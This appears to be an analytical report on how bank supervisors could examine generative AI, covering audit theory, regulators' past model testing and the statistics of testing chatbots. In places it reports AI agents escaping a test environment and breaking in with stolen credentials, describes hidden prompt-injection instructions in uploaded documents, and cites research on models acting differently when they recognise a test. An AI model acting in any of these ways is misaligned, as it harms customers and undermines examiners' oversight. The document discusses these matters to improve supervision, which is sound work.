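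In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). They cited an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a repository for AI software. They warned that unchecked development could threaten the financial system, among other things. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what they wanted in any law:

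- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and backed by consistent benchmarks
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings
- experienced people to make critical safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence (in the usual sense of the word, not the OCC's)
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections

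These demands concern AI developers and wouldn't change how an examiner inspects a bank, but they could give the examiner better evidence about the model behind the bank's chatbot. Public findings about incidents would be especially useful, since examiners' own findings are mostly secret. Federal safety tests would probably cover dangers such as an agent breaking out of its environment, and wouldn't show whether a particular bank's assistant states the bank's late fee correctly.

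### How being auditable can replace being safe

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), set out a well-known theory of how inspection can drift away from what it is meant to protect in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999). He argued that political demands for accountability had produced more auditing than auditors could deliver, and that audits often harmed the organisations they were meant to improve. According to LSE's summary of his research, governments had moved from direct control to relying on regulators and on organisations' control of themselves. Organisations then adopted performance measures that would make them "auditable". *Auditing of AI* (2024) applies his description of financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" to audits of AI systems.

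This process could happen with a chatbot without anyone lying. An examiner can't read every conversation, so the examiner inspects the bank's procedure for reviewing them. The bank needs to prove months later that it followed the procedure, so it has reviewers sign and date a form. Managers then judge reviewers by whether the forms are complete. Eventually everyone treats a full set of forms as proof that the chatbot is safe, although nobody has asked whether the reviewers recognised wrong answers. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes Power's description of what an audit does, "an active process of making things auditable".

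Examiners have similar incentives, according to Michael Hsu, the former acting head of the OCC. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he said that agencies fall back on checklists after a crisis because the people who review examiners' work ask whether they followed procedure, so an examiner who ticks every box is hard to blame. "Box-checking is safe," Hsu said, "but it's not good supervision." The examiner's file can therefore end up as a record of the bank's paperwork.

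If Power's theory holds for AI, banks' inventories should be much more complete than their testing. Suppose a bank lists 300 uses of AI, each with an owner, a purpose, a risk tier and an approval date, but has tested the AI's answers for only 30 of them. An examiner who checked 20 entries for missing fields would find nothing wrong, but one who asked for the test results for those entries would probably get them for only about two. The subjects that examiners are known to raise are consistent with either approach.

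On this view, banks are also likely to prefer controls that leave a signature, even where other controls work better. Human approval records a name and a time for every decision, which a bank can easily show an examiner. A spending limit built into an agent's software may prevent more harm, but it doesn't produce a signed approval for each decision.

Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* fits the theory well. It reports that most banks gave employees Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, without validating it. SR 11-7 was still in force, but these banks had classified Copilot as a productivity tool rather than a model, so an examiner who compared a bank's list of models with its validation reports would have found no gap. This doesn't show that Copilot caused harm or that the banks did no other testing. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many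 AI systems banks have listed and how many they have tested, so the theory's main prediction remains unconfirmed.

### Hsu's argument about categories

Hsu's September 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre used the AAA credit rating as a warning about putting new things in old categories. He has a separate explanation for how a well-documented system can go unexamined. Banks manage models, software and vendors' services through separate processes, usually with separate teams, but a product like ChatGPT is all three, because it calculates outputs, performs tasks and comes from an outside company.

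Within about a week, Hsu asked three banks how they were handling AI and found that each had assigned it to a different group, according to StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026), a podcast transcript. One had given the job to its model risk group, another to its IT staff and the third to the people who manage vendors, though Hsu said "it was basically the same product."

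Each choice could leave a different blind spot. The last column below applies his argument to a bank's customer assistant.

| Category | What the bank's process mainly covers | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the calculations are sound | Actions the assistant takes through other software |
| Software | How the bank builds, tests and releases the code | Answers that change when nobody at the bank has changed the code |
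| Vendor's service | The contract and the vendor's reliability | Wrong answers caused by the bank's own instructions |

All three teams could miss some risks. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the AI will read. For example, a customer could upload a letter containing an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to reveal another customer's details. The attack could work even if the calculations were sound, the bank's code had no ordinary bugs and the vendor was reliable. Hsu therefore doubts that putting the assistant through all three processes is enough. Someone also has to examine what is new about the technology, such as its ability to take instructions from any text it reads.

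He thinks standard validation can't be applied to generative AI. He compares validation and AI evaluation to baseball and golf, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick but take different skills. He would rely more on evaluations of the deployed system's errors, on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and on running a second model alongside it to compare answers. He says a bank could combine its existing processes around each use of AI or build a new one, and he doesn't think a best approach has emerged. He wants banks and regulators to focus on outcomes instead of treating processes as a stand-in for them.

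Hsu's main evidence is the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. Before then, he said in the podcast, banks assessed the risk of derivatives trades with the fund much as they assessed ordinary business loans. The near-collapse showed that the two risks were different. An industry group then wrote detailed practices, and regulators effectively adopted them. Hsu wants banks to write such practices for AI before something goes wrong. He expects regulators to respond to a failure with more model risk management and more human approval, both of which he considers a poor fit for AI agents.

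The analogy makes his worry plausible, but he doesn't identify an AI failure at a bank that was caused by choosing the wrong category. The OCC's November framework, which came after his essay, puts model, vendor and cybersecurity questions in one document. This resembles his idea of combining processes, though the framework still has no separate category for AI risk.

Hsu thinks waiting to adopt AI has become riskier for banks than moving ahead, and he does not want examiners to slow them down. He urges both bankers and regulators to use the tools themselves. An examiner who had tried to trick an assistant with a hidden instruction would be more likely to ask a bank whether it had tried the same thing.

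### Why paperwork can still lead to testing

The best reply to the critics is that requiring paperwork can make a bank run tests it would otherwise skip. To file an honest test report, a bank has to know that it has the system and then test it. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, argued in testimony that model risk guidance and credit laws prompt companies to manage risks before deployment rather than react after harm occurs.

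The Copilot episode also supports this reply. At least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated generative AI by default while SR 11-7 was in force. Most banks that avoided the "model" label did not validate it. Banks therefore seem to have tested generative AI when they had a duty to. But they chose the labels themselves, and the two that validated may already have been more cautious. What those two do after April 2026, now that the guidance no longer covers generative AI, would be better evidence. If they stop validating it, the duty was probably part of the reason they did so before.

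Bankers disagree about whether such a duty makes sense. "You cannot validate a foundation model," an unnamed head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, meaning the general-purpose model underneath a product like Copilot. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, agrees that validation in the traditional sense is difficult. He would still require formal validation of both the generative AI system and each application built on it, because the work exposes weaknesses that other controls can then address. He bases this on tests whose results he kept confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the validation found.

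The trade groups don't speak for everyone in their member banks, either. Senior model risk executives opposed the Bank Policy Institute's call to repeal SR 11-7, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. A written supervisory expectation may have helped them insist on a test when the head of a business wanted to launch, and it also helped justify their jobs.

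Even Power doesn't think auditing always displaces what it is supposed to protect. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021), he argued that audit trails encourage people to keep producing more of them, but also that auditing "may be value-enhancing". A log of a chatbot's answers is an example of a useful audit trail.

However, a duty to test doesn't ensure a good test. A bank in a hurry could satisfy it with fifty easy questions. A company may also fail to test at all, as Massachusetts alleged Earnest did. Paperwork is most likely to improve a system when the bank expects someone to read it critically and ask for the test results behind it.

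### Three questions that divide the two views

Supporters and critics of existing supervision agree that a document can be strong evidence or a mere formality. They disagree about which is more common and what examiners could do about it. Much of that disagreement depends on three questions of fact.

The critics are right to distrust the paperwork if supervisors have tested models themselves and found serious errors that the banks' reports missed. If their results roughly matched the reports, examiners can save time by reading the reports instead. Evidence from older kinds of models is useful, but it may not apply to chatbots.

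Testing generative AI directly could be useful to examiners in principle, but it may not work in practice because the AI's answers vary, vendors change their models, and an examiner has only a few days. If an examiner's test can't distinguish a sound chatbot from a bad one, a careful review of the bank's own testing may be the best available method.

**Do findings change anything?** If banks fix their systems after examiners criticise a missing test or a weak control, criticism of process protects customers and the trade groups' remedy would do harm. If banks mostly rewrite the documents, or take years to fix the fault, better tests alone would achieve little. The case for closer examination depends on favourable answers to all three questions.

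## What supervisors found when they tested models themselves

Supervisors in the United States and Europe have tested banks' models themselves, and they often found problems that the banks' own checks had missed or tolerated. They have built rival models, inspected models on site, given many banks the same portfolio to assess, and run models of their own. All of these models predict defaults or trading losses. None is generative AI, so the results are better evidence about what documents leave out than about chatbots.

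### Rival versions of lenders' credit models

A lender's test report covers only the tests somebody ran. This matters for disparate impact. If a model disadvantages a protected group, the lender may defend it by showing that it meets a legitimate business need, but the defence fails if another model would meet the same need and do less harm. If the lender never looked for such a model, its files can't show whether one exists.

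*Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes how CFPB examiners tested scoring models at credit card lenders. The examiners compared underwriting and pricing across groups and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They traced part of the difference to certain scoring models, some of which used machine learning. They then used open-source software to generate alternative versions of these models, keeping the lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, some alternatives appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the originals.

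For example, suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. Many of the model's variables carry overlapping information about who will repay, so giving one of them less weight may barely affect accuracy. Software can train hundreds of versions of the model and record the accuracy and approval gap for each. If one version approves 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants with almost the same accuracy, the lender has to explain why it needs the original.

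The examiners directed the lenders to run such searches themselves, document the business need behind each model that produced disparities, and record why they chose the version they used. The CFPB reported no rival models at car lenders, whose models sometimes had more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that these lenders had not properly reviewed the variables for fair lending risks and had never validated their method for choosing the reasons they gave rejected applicants. An examiner could discover both gaps by asking for the missing work, without testing the models.

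The evidence has large gaps. The CFPB named no lenders and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the disparities shrank or how close "comparable" accuracy was. It also warned that a finding written in the plural might concern only one institution. The lenders' side of the argument is missing too.

According to the law firm Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month*, the CFPB published the findings on 17 January 2025, three days before a new administration took office. When the agency dropped disparate impact from its main credit discrimination rule in 2026, it gave up the main federal legal basis for ordering a lender to look for a less discriminatory model. States such as Illinois and Massachusetts could still use the technique, but they would need data scientists like those on the CFPB's examination teams.

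### Two hundred investigations of approved models

European supervisors have tested models on a much larger scale, because the models help determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the money that shareholders lose before depositors do. The minimum is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. If a bank lends €100 million at a risk weight of 50%, the loans count as €50 million, and at the basic minimum of 8% the bank needs €4 million of capital. If its model lowers the weight to 40%, the bank needs only €3.2 million. Large banks may use their own models to calculate risk weights once a supervisor has approved them, so they gain when the models underestimate risk.

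The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, began re-examining these approved models in 2016. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Investigators found more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 29 per investigation, and the ECB rated about 30% of them severe.

Estimates of loss given default, the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower defaults, had the worst results. For loans to households and small businesses, 95% of the investigations that covered this estimate led to at least one severe finding, compared with 67% for the probability of default. Every investigation of loss given default for these loans found a problem in how the bank had calculated its actual past losses, which is fairly basic work.

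The banks' own checking was often weak as well. Every investigation of models for counterparty credit risk (the risk that the other party to a derivatives trade fails to pay) found a fault in validation or governance, and in 60% of them the fault was severe. In a separate review of how banks managed their credit models in general, most findings concerned the validation team, the gradual rollout of models across a bank's portfolios, and the handling of model changes. These findings weaken the case for examiners relying on a bank's validators.

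The ECB estimated that the restrictions it imposed and the model changes it approved would raise risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion, for the models it had investigated. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, banks would need about €22 billion more capital. In its press release, the ECB (2021) said the increase arose because banks had held more risk than they had estimated.

The €275 billion reflects a mix of errors, precautions and changes of interpretation. The ECB acknowledged that some findings arose because national supervisors had read the same rules differently, or because the rules had been unclear. Some of the restrictions were precautions for portfolios with few past defaults. The ECB was also assessing its own project, although it had little reason to exaggerate the faults of models that supervisors had approved.

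The choice of models also limits the result. The ECB investigated nearly all the market and counterparty models, but there were too many credit models to investigate them all. It chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst, so the credit models it left out probably had fewer serious faults. It also concluded that banks could keep using their models, subject to the restrictions.

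Investigators used standard data requests and a common set of inspection techniques, and they reviewed data quality in every credit risk investigation. This went well beyond reading a validation report. But the totals don't separate faults found by recalculation from those an expert could have found by reading the file, so they don't show exactly how much the testing added.

The ECB's orders also depended on how precise the rules were. Where the rules were prescriptive, as they are for calculating a default rate, the ECB was more likely to make the bank change the calculation. Where banks could design their own method, it often told them to document, analyse and justify it better. US banks have even more freedom with generative AI. A supervisor who tested their chatbots thoroughly might therefore still ask for more paperwork, because no rule specifies what the chatbot should have done.

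### One portfolio and forty-three answers

A supervisor can also test models without visiting banks by sending them all the same problem. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the European Union, has done this for more than a decade. In an early exercise, it asked banks to apply their models to a hypothetical portfolio of debt, according to GlobalCapital's *EBA wants transparency to counter RWA variations*. Six months earlier, the EBA had reported that differences in banks' methods could account for half the variation in their risk-weighted assets.

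The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) contains the latest results for trading models. The EBA specified 105 financial instruments, such as shares and currency contracts, and combined them into portfolios. It had 43 banks in 13 countries value the instruments and estimate the portfolios' risk with the models they use for their own trading. Because every bank assessed the same holdings, differences in the answers must come from the models, the data or how each bank read the instructions.

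The EBA measures disagreement by interquartile dispersion. It takes the estimate a quarter of the way up the ranking (Q1) and the one three-quarters of the way up (Q3), and divides their difference by their sum:

dispersion = (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1)

Rearranging this gives the ratio of the higher estimate to the lower one, which is easier to picture:

Q3 / Q1 = (1 + dispersion) / (1 − dispersion)

The average dispersion for value at risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only about 1% of the time, was 14%. This means that if the bank at the low end of the range estimated €10 million, the bank at the high end would have estimated about €13 million. With the same low estimate, the high estimate would be about €17 million for stressed value at risk, which uses data from a past period of turmoil and had a dispersion of 27%. It would be €25 million for the incremental risk charge, which covers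 defaults and downgrades among traded debt and had a dispersion of 43%. Half of the banks' estimates would fall outside these ranges.

No single bank's validation report could have revealed this difference between banks. Each of the 43 reports could contain a reasonable defence of the bank's method, and a supervisor reading them one at a time would have little idea that another bank's equally reasonable method gave an answer two and a half times as high.

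The EBA then tried to find out why the banks disagreed. It took each bank's daily gains and losses on the portfolios over a year and calculated value at risk from them, using the same method for every bank. The estimates generally moved closer together but still differed, so the banks' choice of method explained only part of the disagreement. Stressed estimates also converged when the EBA compared only banks that had used the same period of turmoil. Banking rules permit different periods, so some of the spread reflects choices that supervisors had already accepted.

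Some of the apparent disagreement came from unclear instructions rather than risk. For foreign exchange instruments, dispersion in the banks' basic valuations fell from 19% in the 2024 exercise to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA had clarified how banks should record one type of currency contract. A reader of the 2024 results could easily have blamed the models for the wider dispersion.

National supervisors received a list of the outliers and raised them with the banks. According to the EBA's summary (2026), the supervisors considered most of the deviations justified. Agreement among the banks is also weak evidence, because if all 43 had ignored the same risk, their answers would still cluster and no bank would stand out.

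### Estimates checked against defaults

Credit models allow a better check, because borrowers eventually repay or default. The EBA (2026) compared European banks' estimated default probabilities with their average default rates over ten years. On average, the estimates were higher than the default rates for every type of loan. This is reassuring evidence against the suspicion that banks always understate these probabilities. But banks with similar default records often gave quite different estimates, and the EBA could not explain the difference by risk alone.

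National supervisors judged almost half of the estimates adequate. In several types of portfolio, they found that around 10–13% were too low without good reason, while unjustified overestimates rarely exceeded 5%. One would expect this imbalance if banks prefer to hold less capital, although EU law also directs supervisors to correct underestimates in particular. In an earlier exercise, supervisors judged that almost one bank in six had flawed models that understated its capital needs, according to Risk.net's *EU banks punished over lowball credit risk estimates*. Two of the 17 banks facing follow-up inspections were to receive higher capital requirements.

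The 2025 exercise also contains the best evidence that another test may add little. When the EBA asked supervisors how they had used the comparison, they said in 49% of responses that they had not used it to identify new underestimates. In many cases they already knew about the problem and were dealing with it. The ECB, however, had used earlier rounds to help choose which models to investigate. This suggests that a comparison that takes little work is most valuable before a close inspection and much less so afterwards.

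Academic research on the years before these reviews is less reassuring. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) used loan-level data to study German banks that began using their own models for capital requirements in 2007. It found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by the models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than their reported estimates implied, and that the unexpected financial crisis doesn't fully explain the gap.

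Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults. They used American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company together. Each bank estimates the probability that the company will default, so estimates for the same borrower should be close. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, tended to give lower ones. Their estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well than the estimates of banks with more capital did, which suggests that the banks with less capital were under-reporting risk. A supervisor can get this kind of evidence only by comparing a bank's estimates with records made for another purpose.

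The German results and the EBA's need not conflict. Regulators have since made banks add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, and the ten years to 2024 included no banking crisis like that of 2008. Supervisors have also spent years correcting the models. The EBA thinks this work may partly explain why the range containing nearly all banks' average default estimates for companies narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025.

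### The Federal Reserve's own models

The Federal Reserve runs its stress test with its own models instead of checking the banks' models. It projects each large bank's losses and income in a hypothetical severe recession, and the results normally help set the bank's capital requirement. The banks supply the data for the Federal Reserve's models, mostly through regular regulatory reports (Federal Reserve, 2026).

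In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, share prices fell by 58% and commercial property lost 39% of its value. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of nearly $708 billion at 32 banks. It projected that their main capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, far above the minimum of 4.5%. The Federal Reserve uses the same models for all 32 banks, so a bank can't improve its result by adopting a more favorable model.

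A supervisor's model can also be wrong, and its errors affect every bank. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, the projected fall in the capital ratio was unusually small, at 1.8 percentage points. The Fed said this partly reflected "unintended volatility" in its models, according to Reg Report's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). The Fed then left the models largely unchanged for 2026 while the public commented on them, and froze the capital requirements based on the test until 2027.

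Banks had long wanted to see and challenge the Federal Reserve's stress test models, and trade groups sued it over this in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models' documentation every year and take comments on material changes (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). It adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, along with a rule to average results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). Bao Yilong reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that the averaging starts in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half.

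Michael Barr cast the vote against. He had argued that full disclosure would let banks "game the results", according to the law firm Orrick (2025). A bank that knows the models and the scenario can arrange its assets to do well in that one recession while remaining exposed to others. He warned that the test would then provide "false comfort", according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. He also thought that seeking comment every year would slow changes to the models, and he saw the freeze as proof, according to his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026).

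The trade groups replied that openness makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan. The trouble in 2025 suggests they have a fair point, because outsiders can't correct a faulty model they have never seen. But Barr's objection would be even stronger for a test of chatbots, because a bank could give its chatbot the right answers to a published list of questions in an afternoon, much faster than it could rebuild its loan book.

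### What carries over to generative AI

The tests differ in what the supervisor contributed and in what the result could be compared with.

| Test | From the supervisor | From the bank or lender | Comparison for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB's model search | Rival models | Its model and lending records | The original model's accuracy and disparities |
| ECB's review | Investigators and common methods | Models, data and documents | Legal requirements; past defaults and losses |
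| EBA's market risk exercise | The portfolios | Its model's estimates | Other banks' estimates |
| EBA's credit risk exercise | Analysis of the spread | Estimates for its own borrowers | Other banks' estimates; ten years of defaults |
| Federal Reserve's stress test | Models and a scenario | Data on its loans and finances | Minimum capital ratios |

All five relied on the bank for something important. A chatbot is easier to test in one respect, because an examiner can type a question into it. The last column is the harder part, because most of a chatbot's answers can't be checked against a later event, and 43 of them can't be averaged.

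Comparing banks would still work for some questions. The legal deadline for reporting an error on a bank statement is the same at every US bank, so a supervisor could ask 43 banks' chatbots about it and count the wrong answers. Questions about a bank's own late fee would need a separate answer key for each bank. The supervisor would also have to word the questions carefully, because much of the disagreement about currency contracts disappeared once the EBA clarified its instructions.

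Agreement among chatbots would be weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among trading models. European banks mostly built their own trading models, so similar answers usually came from independent teams. If 30 banks rent the same language model, they may all give the same wrong answer, and the comparison would flag the few other banks that got it right.

The CFPB's method applies best where generative AI makes a lending decision. If a language model estimates applicants' probability of default, the bank will eventually learn who defaulted. Examiners could then measure the model's accuracy and its effect on different groups, much as they did for the card lenders. They could not easily retrain a vendor's model to produce an alternative, but they could change the bank's instructions or remove some of the data and run the same applications again.

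Scale is another obstacle to supervisors testing generative AI themselves. The Federal Reserve can run its own models because large banks already report detailed loan data in a standard form. US banks file no comparable report on their chatbots' errors, so a supervisor would have to start collecting that data. The ECB's review took more than four years and still couldn't cover every credit model, and those models change far less often than a vendor's language model.

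The ECB found faults in both banks' formulas and their validation, and the validation faults are more likely to recur with generative AI. Those banks had years of records to check their models against, detailed rules to follow and a supervisor whose approval they needed. A bank testing a chatbot has fewer records, less detailed rules and less need for a supervisor's approval. An examiner who receives a good test report for a chatbot therefore has reason to repeat some of the test questions before relying on the report.

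## Whether an examiner could test a generative system well

An examiner could measure a bank chatbot's common errors fairly well by asking it questions, but measuring rare ones would take far more questions than an examination allows. The examiner would also have to cope with secretive vendors, frequent updates and agents that work across several systems. Supervisors in the UK and Hong Kong have set up something closer to live testing, though they leave the tests to the firms.

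### What a thousand good answers prove

Suppose a chatbot answers 500,000 questions a month. An examiner asks it 1,000 questions and finds no bad answer. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives a simple rule:

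p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot gives no bad answers to 1,000 test questions, the upper bound on its rate of bad answers is 0.3%, or 1,500 a month. The actual rate may be much lower, but an examiner would need more than 1,000 questions to show that.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad answers a month at that rate | Marking time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15,000 | 3 hours |
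| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,500 | 33 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 150 | 333 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5 | 10,000 hours |

To put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of bad answers, the examiner would need about 300,000 trials without one, and marking them would take one person about five years. If 1,000 trials produced one bad answer, the upper bound would be about 0.47%, higher than if they had produced none.

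A small test is much better at exposing a poor chatbot. If 1% of its answers were bad, 300 questions would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The examiner can also concentrate the questions on subjects where mistakes do the most harm. If 20,000 of the month's questions concern the deadline for disputing a charge, 1,000 trials on that subject with no bad answers would put the upper bound at 60 bad answers about it a month.

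Software could do most of the marking. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has run trials of generative AI with the banks it supervises. Its *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) explains how a second language model can score a chatbot's answers against written criteria. If this judge model wrongly flagged 1% of 300,000 good answers, people could recheck those 3,000 in about 100 hours. If it also missed a fifth of the bad answers at random, and the recheck confirmed no bad answers, the test would still put an upper bound of about 1 in 80,000 on the failure rate. But the misses may not be random. If the judge model uses the wrong dispute deadline, it will pass every answer that makes the same mistake, however many questions the examiner asks.

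### Where the assumptions fail

Trials are not independent when the questions resemble one another. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 50 subjects, with 20 wordings of each. The chatbot will probably get most of the 20 questions on wire transfers right if the bank's document on the subject is correct, and most of them wrong if it is out of date, so the later wordings add little information. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 trials provide only as much information as about 95 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 3%, or nearly 16,000 bad answers a month.

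The test questions must also resemble what customers ask. Suppose the examiner writes them all in English, but 2% of the month's customer questions are in Spanish. The chatbot could get all 10,000 of those wrong and still pass. Customers also make typos, don't say which card they mean, and ask follow-up questions that depend on the chatbot's last answer.

An examiner could avoid much of this problem by marking a random sample of last month's logged answers. The same formula applies, and the questions are ones that customers actually asked. The examiner would need complete logs, and access to some customers' accounts to check whether the answers were right. The examiner also couldn't tell from the logs how the chatbot will handle a product that the bank launches next month.

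Finally, the bound applies only to the version the examiner tested, so it gives no assurance about a new language model if the vendor replaces the old one the next day. The bank can rerun the saved questions after each update, but the wording of almost every answer may change, so a person or a program has to mark them all again.

Companies have raised similar doubts in the UK. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, received 67 responses when it proposed live testing of AI in 2025, including 52 from organisations it does not regulate, such as consultancies, universities and technology companies. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that some respondents warned that a model can behave very differently in use than in validation. Respondents also disagreed about whether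 anyone can validate these models adequately.

An examiner who measured a chatbot's accuracy precisely, even at 99.7%, would still have to decide whether that was good enough. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or whether it should be 95%, and whether an AI system should match the people it replaces or do much better.

### Questions meant to make the chatbot fail

Examiners could find some rare failures much faster by looking for them than by sampling at random. Suppose a chatbot confuses the rules for disputing debit card charges with those for credit cards, but only when a customer mentions both cards, which happens in 1 in 50,000 conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have about a 2% chance of including one that mentions both. An examiner who knows that different laws cover the two cards might mention both within the first ten questions.

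An examiner needs only one bad answer to prove that a failure can happen. The HKMA describes several ways to search for failures, including giving the model misspelt questions, contradictory statements and inputs that a computer has optimised to mislead it. An examiner could also upload a document with hidden instructions to see whether the chatbot follows them.

These questions can't measure how often the chatbot fails for customers. If 5 of 50 attempts to make it misbehave succeed, the 10% success rate depends mainly on which attempts the examiner chose, and a more skilled tester might have succeeded 20 times. If all 50 fail, the chatbot may be robust or the examiner may lack skill at this kind of testing. The rule of three would then give a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/50, or 6%, on the success rate, but only for attempts drawn from the same source as those 50, and next month's attacks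 won't be.

For security, how often the system fails hardly matters, because an attacker who finds one instruction that works can use it thousands of times. The examiner needs to know whether the bank can fix the weakness. A bank might block the examiner's exact sentence without fixing the underlying fault, so the retest should use new wording.

A sensible test would therefore keep two separate sets of results. The examiner would use the random sample to estimate how many ordinary customers get bad answers, and the targeted questions to list faults to fix. Combining the two sets would give a percentage with no clear meaning.

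### Vendors, updates and agents

An examiner who uses the chatbot as customers do tests the vendor's model together with the bank's instructions, documents and filters. But without access to the model, an examiner usually can't tell why an answer was wrong or predict which other questions will produce the same mistake. Some of the strongest techniques for finding inputs that mislead a model use its internal calculations, which vendors rarely share.

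Respondents to the FCA complained that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error. An examiner can ask the bank for a model's version number and the dates of recent updates to find out whether it has changed since a test, but the bank may not have these unless its contract entitles it to them.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC can examine certain services that a vendor performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) lacks this power, so its examiners can ask a credit union about its vendor but can't examine the vendor's service directly. Credit unions usually can't afford to build AI themselves, so they buy it for jobs such as loan decisions and customer support.

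In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider closing this gap, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. The NCUA's guidance on model risk is also limited to models of interest rate risk. GAO recommended broader guidance, and in March 2026 the NCUA reported that it had put up a web page of AI resources. GAO did not consider this a substitute for detailed guidance and kept its recommendation open.

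Agents are harder to test than chatbots because their mistakes accumulate. If an agent takes ten steps to process a refund and each step goes wrong 1% of the time, nearly 10% of refunds will contain at least one mistake. The examiner also can't safely run thousands of trials with customers' money. The bank would need a copy of its payment system with invented accounts, and the agent might behave differently if the copy lacked the delays and odd records of the real system. Some respondents to the FCA said that firms usually evaluate models one at a time but increasingly use them in chains. A test therefore also has to cover how the models affect one another.

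Agents are in one respect easier to grade than systems that only write text. Software can check whether the right customer received $40 exactly once, while a person may have to judge whether an explanation of a refund was clear. An examiner could run 3,000 invented refunds overnight on a test copy of the system. If none failed and the copy was realistic, the examiner could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%.

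### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because the conversation looks like a test. In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from ordinary use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans.

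A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's answers. Bronson Schoen and colleagues found evidence that it can in another 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. The models took fewer of these actions when they recognised that they were being tested than when they did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

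These findings probably matter little for a question about a late fee, which looks much the same whether an examiner or a customer types it. They matter more when an examiner tries to tempt an agent into making an unauthorised payment, because an invented customer with a strangely convenient password is easy to recognise as a test. Examiners could base their scenarios on real cases and have the bank send them through its usual channels. They could also compare the test results with a sample of logged answers on the same subjects. If the chatbot made one mistake per thousand answers in the test and ten per thousand in the logs, the examiner shouldn't rely on the test.

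### Who would do the testing

Examiners' skills may be a bigger obstacle than their number. Suppose 500 national banks had customer chatbots and each test took one examiner three weeks a year, including writing the questions and marking the answers. That would occupy about 33 people full time, or just over 1% of the OCC's examiners. But each would need to know consumer law, sampling and how to attack a language model, and few people know all three.

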